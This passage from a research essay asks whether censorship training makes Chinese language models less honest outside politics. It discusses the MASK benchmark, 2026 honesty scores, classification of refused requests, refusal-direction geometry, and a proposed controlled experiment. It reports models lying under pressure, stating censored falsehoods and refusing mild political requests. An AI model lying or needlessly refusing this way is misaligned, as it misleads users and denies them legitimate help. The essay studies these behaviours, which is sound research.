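If the existing Chinese models resemble GPT-4o after the fish recipes, they will look honest on ordinary questions and may be dishonest only when a prompt hints at politics. CrowdStrike's disputed finding about code for Tibet would fit this pattern. To test for this, researchers would have to ask each question both in a neutral form and with a political hint, for example by making the patient in a medical question a Uyghur. They would also have to ask American models the same pairs for comparison.

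## Are the censored models less honest outside politics?

No published study appears to have tested whether censorship training makes a model less honest about subjects outside politics. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a set of general honesty scores for Chinese and non-Chinese models, but these compare finished products from different companies, so they can't isolate the effect of censorship training. Naseh and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a small Qwen model on a few of DeepSeek-R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, but those scores measure skill rather than honesty.

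### How MASK separates lying from error

Most of the honesty scores come from MASK, the test of lying under pressure that Hu and colleagues used in their training experiments. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure how much a model knows. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one is inaccurate but not dishonest.

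Each test item centres on a proposition with a definite answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. They then send a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance while it drafts a press statement or a grant proposal. A second language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them. The true poverty rate was 11.4%, so the possible results include these:

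| Answer to the neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Counted as a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Yes | No |
| Inconsistent | Anything | No clear belief | No |

The full set has 1,500 items, 500 of which the researchers keep private so that developers can't train on them. On a sample of 150, verdicts based on hand-assigned labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the automatic verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

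In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

### The newest scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores from May 2026 for eight models, three of them Chinese. The scores come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, which created MASK with Scale AI. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center evaluates every model itself on the same tasks, so differences in how companies test their own models don't affect the comparison.

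The table adds two related measures from the same dashboard. One measures deception in text-based games where the model pursues a goal. The other, miscalibration, is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on expert academic questions. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Country | Lying under pressure (MASK) | Deception in games | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 9.9 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
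| GLM 5.1 | China | 15.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 17.1 | 56.0 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 32.6 | 54.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | China | 38.5 | 60.1 | 66.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | United States | 48.3 | 53.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 53.8 | 55.7 | 50.3 |
| Mistral Large | France | 58.6 | 66.1 | 80.5 |

MASK shows no sign that the Chinese models lie more, since they average 29.0 and the American ones 32.3. The two groups also differ little on the games. Calibration looks worse for the Chinese models, since all three score worse than all four American ones. But the French model, which had no Chinese censorship training, scored worst of all, and a model that knows fewer answers will score badly unless it lowers its confidence.

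Of the three Chinese models, GLM lied least on MASK and Qwen lied most. Slightly earlier versions ranked in the same order for censorship in their answers to CEIAS's questions about Taiwan. This hints at a link between censorship and lying, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

A comparison of two older DeepSeek models points the other way. Ren and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 lied on 53.5% of items and R1 on 42.9%. Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, shows a similar gap on the private items, with 55.5% for a later version of V3 and 42.7% for R1. Naseh and colleagues found far more censorship in R1 than in V3, although they chose questions on which R1 had failed. If censorship training strongly increased lying in general, R1 should have lied more than V3. But R1 was also extensively trained in reasoning, which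 could have made it more honest and hidden a harmful effect of the censorship.

### Why the rankings can't isolate censorship training

The American models' scores range from 9.9 to 53.8, though none of their developers has to satisfy a Chinese regulator. Whatever causes the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could also cause a gap between either of them and Qwen. For example, companies differ in how much they reward a model for following instructions, and a model that follows instructions faithfully may also lie when told to. In most categories of MASK's private set, 15% to 25% of the prompts openly ask for the false position, and in the disinformation category about half do.

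The choice of prompts may also favour the Chinese models. Scale AI reports that contributors wrote the prompts to defeat seven models, all from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Prompts that made earlier American models lie may work better on their successors than on models from other companies.

A more serious difficulty is that MASK does not count evasion as lying. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 items. If censorship training made it evasive about everything, it might evade 15 of those 40, and its lying rate would fall to 25% even though it told the truth no more often. Evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses on Scale AI's leaderboard, enough to change the models' ranking considerably. A comparison would need the share of honest answers as well as the share of lies, but the Future of Life Institute's table gives only one MASK figure per model.

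MASK would also miss the kind of falsehood that censored models produce about China. It treats the answers a model gives without pressure as its real beliefs, but a censored model denies the facts even under ordinary questioning. If a model denied, with or without pressure, that soldiers had killed protesters in 1989, MASK would record a mistaken belief and no lie. If the habit spread to medicine and the model gave false reassurance about a drug whenever anyone asked, its accuracy would likewise fall without its lying rate rising. Detecting these falsehoods would require another way to uncover the model's knowledge, such as the prompting methods that recover suppressed facts about China.

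The scores give some reason to doubt that Chinese models are much more likely to lie under pressure. They don't rule out a moderate effect of censorship training, and they provide little evidence about falsehoods models produce without pressure.

### Judging requests that the models won't help with

A loss of honesty might also show up as distorted judgement. A model that has learned to treat criticism of the Chinese government as dangerous could misdescribe the criticism as well as refuse to help with it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tests for this. Liu and colleagues reused the requests from their experiment on political help, but asked four Chinese models to classify them instead of carrying them out. The models had to decide whether each request involved organising other people or only expressing an opinion. The test was in Chinese and used two wordings.

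DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 classified every request. Together they correctly labelled 95.2% of the mild criticism as not involving organisation, and they recognised every non-political request to organise people. Yet the four Chinese models refused 41.7% of the time when asked in English to help with mild criticism. The models could assess a request accurately even when they refused to help with it.

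Unlike the other models, Doubao refused to classify 62 of the 432 political items, nearly all of them requests to organise people in China. It declined to classify 84.7% of all such requests but none of the 24 comparable non-political ones. Its restriction therefore covers judging requests as well as helping with them, though only on a narrow subject.

The result for the other three models weakly supports the compartment hypothesis. The wording of a request usually shows whether it involves recruiting people, so a model can classify it without stating any forbidden fact. The task also gives the model no reason to lie. A harder test would be to ask a model why it refused a request, then compare the reason with its own classification of that request. If the model said it refused to write a letter to a newspaper because the letter might draw a crowd, but had labelled the same letter as harmless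 opinion, its explanation would contradict its own classification.

The comparison also mixes languages, since the models classified in Chinese and the 41.7% figure comes from requests in English. The models deflected far more often in Chinese, so an exact comparison would need to count deflections too.

### Compartment or shared mechanism?

The Qwen3 models can spot their own false answers about China, at least when those answers seem to come from another model. Their training changed what they say without destroying their ability to judge it. But this doesn't show whether their dishonesty is confined to censored subjects or extends beyond them, because a model can judge honesty well and still be dishonest about many subjects. In the MASK experiment, GPT-4o could usually identify its own lies, yet it lied on 44.5% of the items.

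Training the same models to be honest about subjects unrelated to China also made them franker about China. This suggests that general honesty and censorship share some mechanism inside the model. One might then expect censorship training to reduce general honesty as well.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, training on everyday instructions also loosened the censorship, though less than training on honesty examples did. Only the additional loosening from the honesty examples suggests a shared mechanism, and the evidence for that difference is tentative.

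Even if training a model to be honest in general makes it more honest about censored topics, training it to censor those topics doesn't necessarily make it less honest elsewhere. Honesty training may teach a broad rule that also covers Tiananmen. Censorship training comes with a large amount of ordinary data in which the model answers truthfully, and this teaches it to censor only certain topics.

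### What nearly perpendicular directions mean

Frank looked for a link inside the models. He compared each model's political direction with its safety direction, the one for harmful requests. To measure how closely two directions **u** and **v** align, he used their cosine:

cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If censorship used the same mechanism as refusing dangerous requests, one might expect a cosine well above zero.

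Four of the five models showed almost no alignment. The cosine did not exceed 0.07 at any depth in Qwen3-8B, the distilled DeepSeek-R1-7B or Microsoft's Phi, and it stayed between −0.14 and 0.06 in Yi-1.5-9B. The exception was GLM-4-9B, with a cosine of 0.93 in its early layers. When Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of prompts, that figure fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. The estimates also depend on the number of prompts. Frank found a cosine of 0.83 for Yi with eight pairs of safety prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

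This result provides very little evidence about honesty because it compares political evasion with safety refusal. A model might use separate mechanisms for political evasion and for refusing to help build bombs, but still use one mechanism to mislead people about both Tibet and medicine. In addition, the political direction represents the subject of a question, not whether the model answers it truthfully.

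A cosine near zero also doesn't show that a developer deliberately kept the two directions apart. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so it is normal for them to be nearly perpendicular. Phi comes from an American company and Yi seldom refuses political questions, yet both gave the same result as the more heavily censored Qwen and DeepSeek models.

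Frank acknowledges that perpendicular directions can still interact. With its refusal direction removed, Qwen3-32B stated more of the facts about China, although the repair training after the edit may have contributed. To test the general-trait hypothesis, researchers would have to compare a direction for false answers about China with one for false answers about another subject, such as chemistry. They would also have to check whether removing either direction changed the model's honesty on the other subject.

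### The missing experiment

Researchers could make the missing comparison by starting with a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to answer users, and checking that it knows the political facts in question. They would then give two copies of it the same post-training, except that one copy would learn to refuse questions about those facts or misstate them, while the other would see the same questions with accurate answers of similar length.

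Hu and colleagues found that training on correct answers can slightly raise a model's honesty. A gap in honesty between the two copies could therefore come partly from an improvement in the one trained on accurate answers. Comparing both with a third copy, trained on harmless questions instead of political ones, would show whether it did.

The researchers would test honesty on subjects such as medicine, law and the model's own abilities, leaving out anything close to Chinese politics. They would need both MASK's pressured questions and plain ones. The second copy would help detect lies that MASK misses. If it stated a drug's risks correctly while the censored copy denied them under ordinary questioning, the researchers could use prefilling or unrelated examples to check whether the censored copy still had the knowledge.

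The test has to be large enough to detect a plausible effect. Suppose that the uncensored copy lies on 20% of prompts and the censored one on 25%. The number of prompts needed for each copy is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two lying rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power). The calculation is then

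*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

MASK's 1,500 items would be enough, provided that no more than about 400 have to be removed for touching on politics. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 prompts per copy. The items most like the censored questions, which concern widely documented facts, make up only about a fifth of the benchmark. With about 310 of those, the smallest rise the experiment could reliably detect would be from 20% to about 30%.

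The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing both copies' answers to the same prompts, prompt by prompt, would usually require fewer prompts.

More prompts can't make up for having only one copy of each kind of model. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two copies trained on identical data can end up with different lying rates. Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points. The difference between two single copies would then have a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a gap of five points could easily arise by chance. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about six training runs of each kind, even if the researchers measured every copy's lying rate perfectly.

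Finding no difference would also be informative with 1,090 prompts. If both copies lied on 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. Several runs with the same result would rule out a large general loss of honesty from that training, though not a small one.

A university laboratory could afford to do this training on a small model, because ten censored replies were enough to make a small Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. The result would show what the laboratory's own censorship examples can do to a small model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other developers could answer the question for the models people use, because they have the real political examples and could leave them out of one training run.
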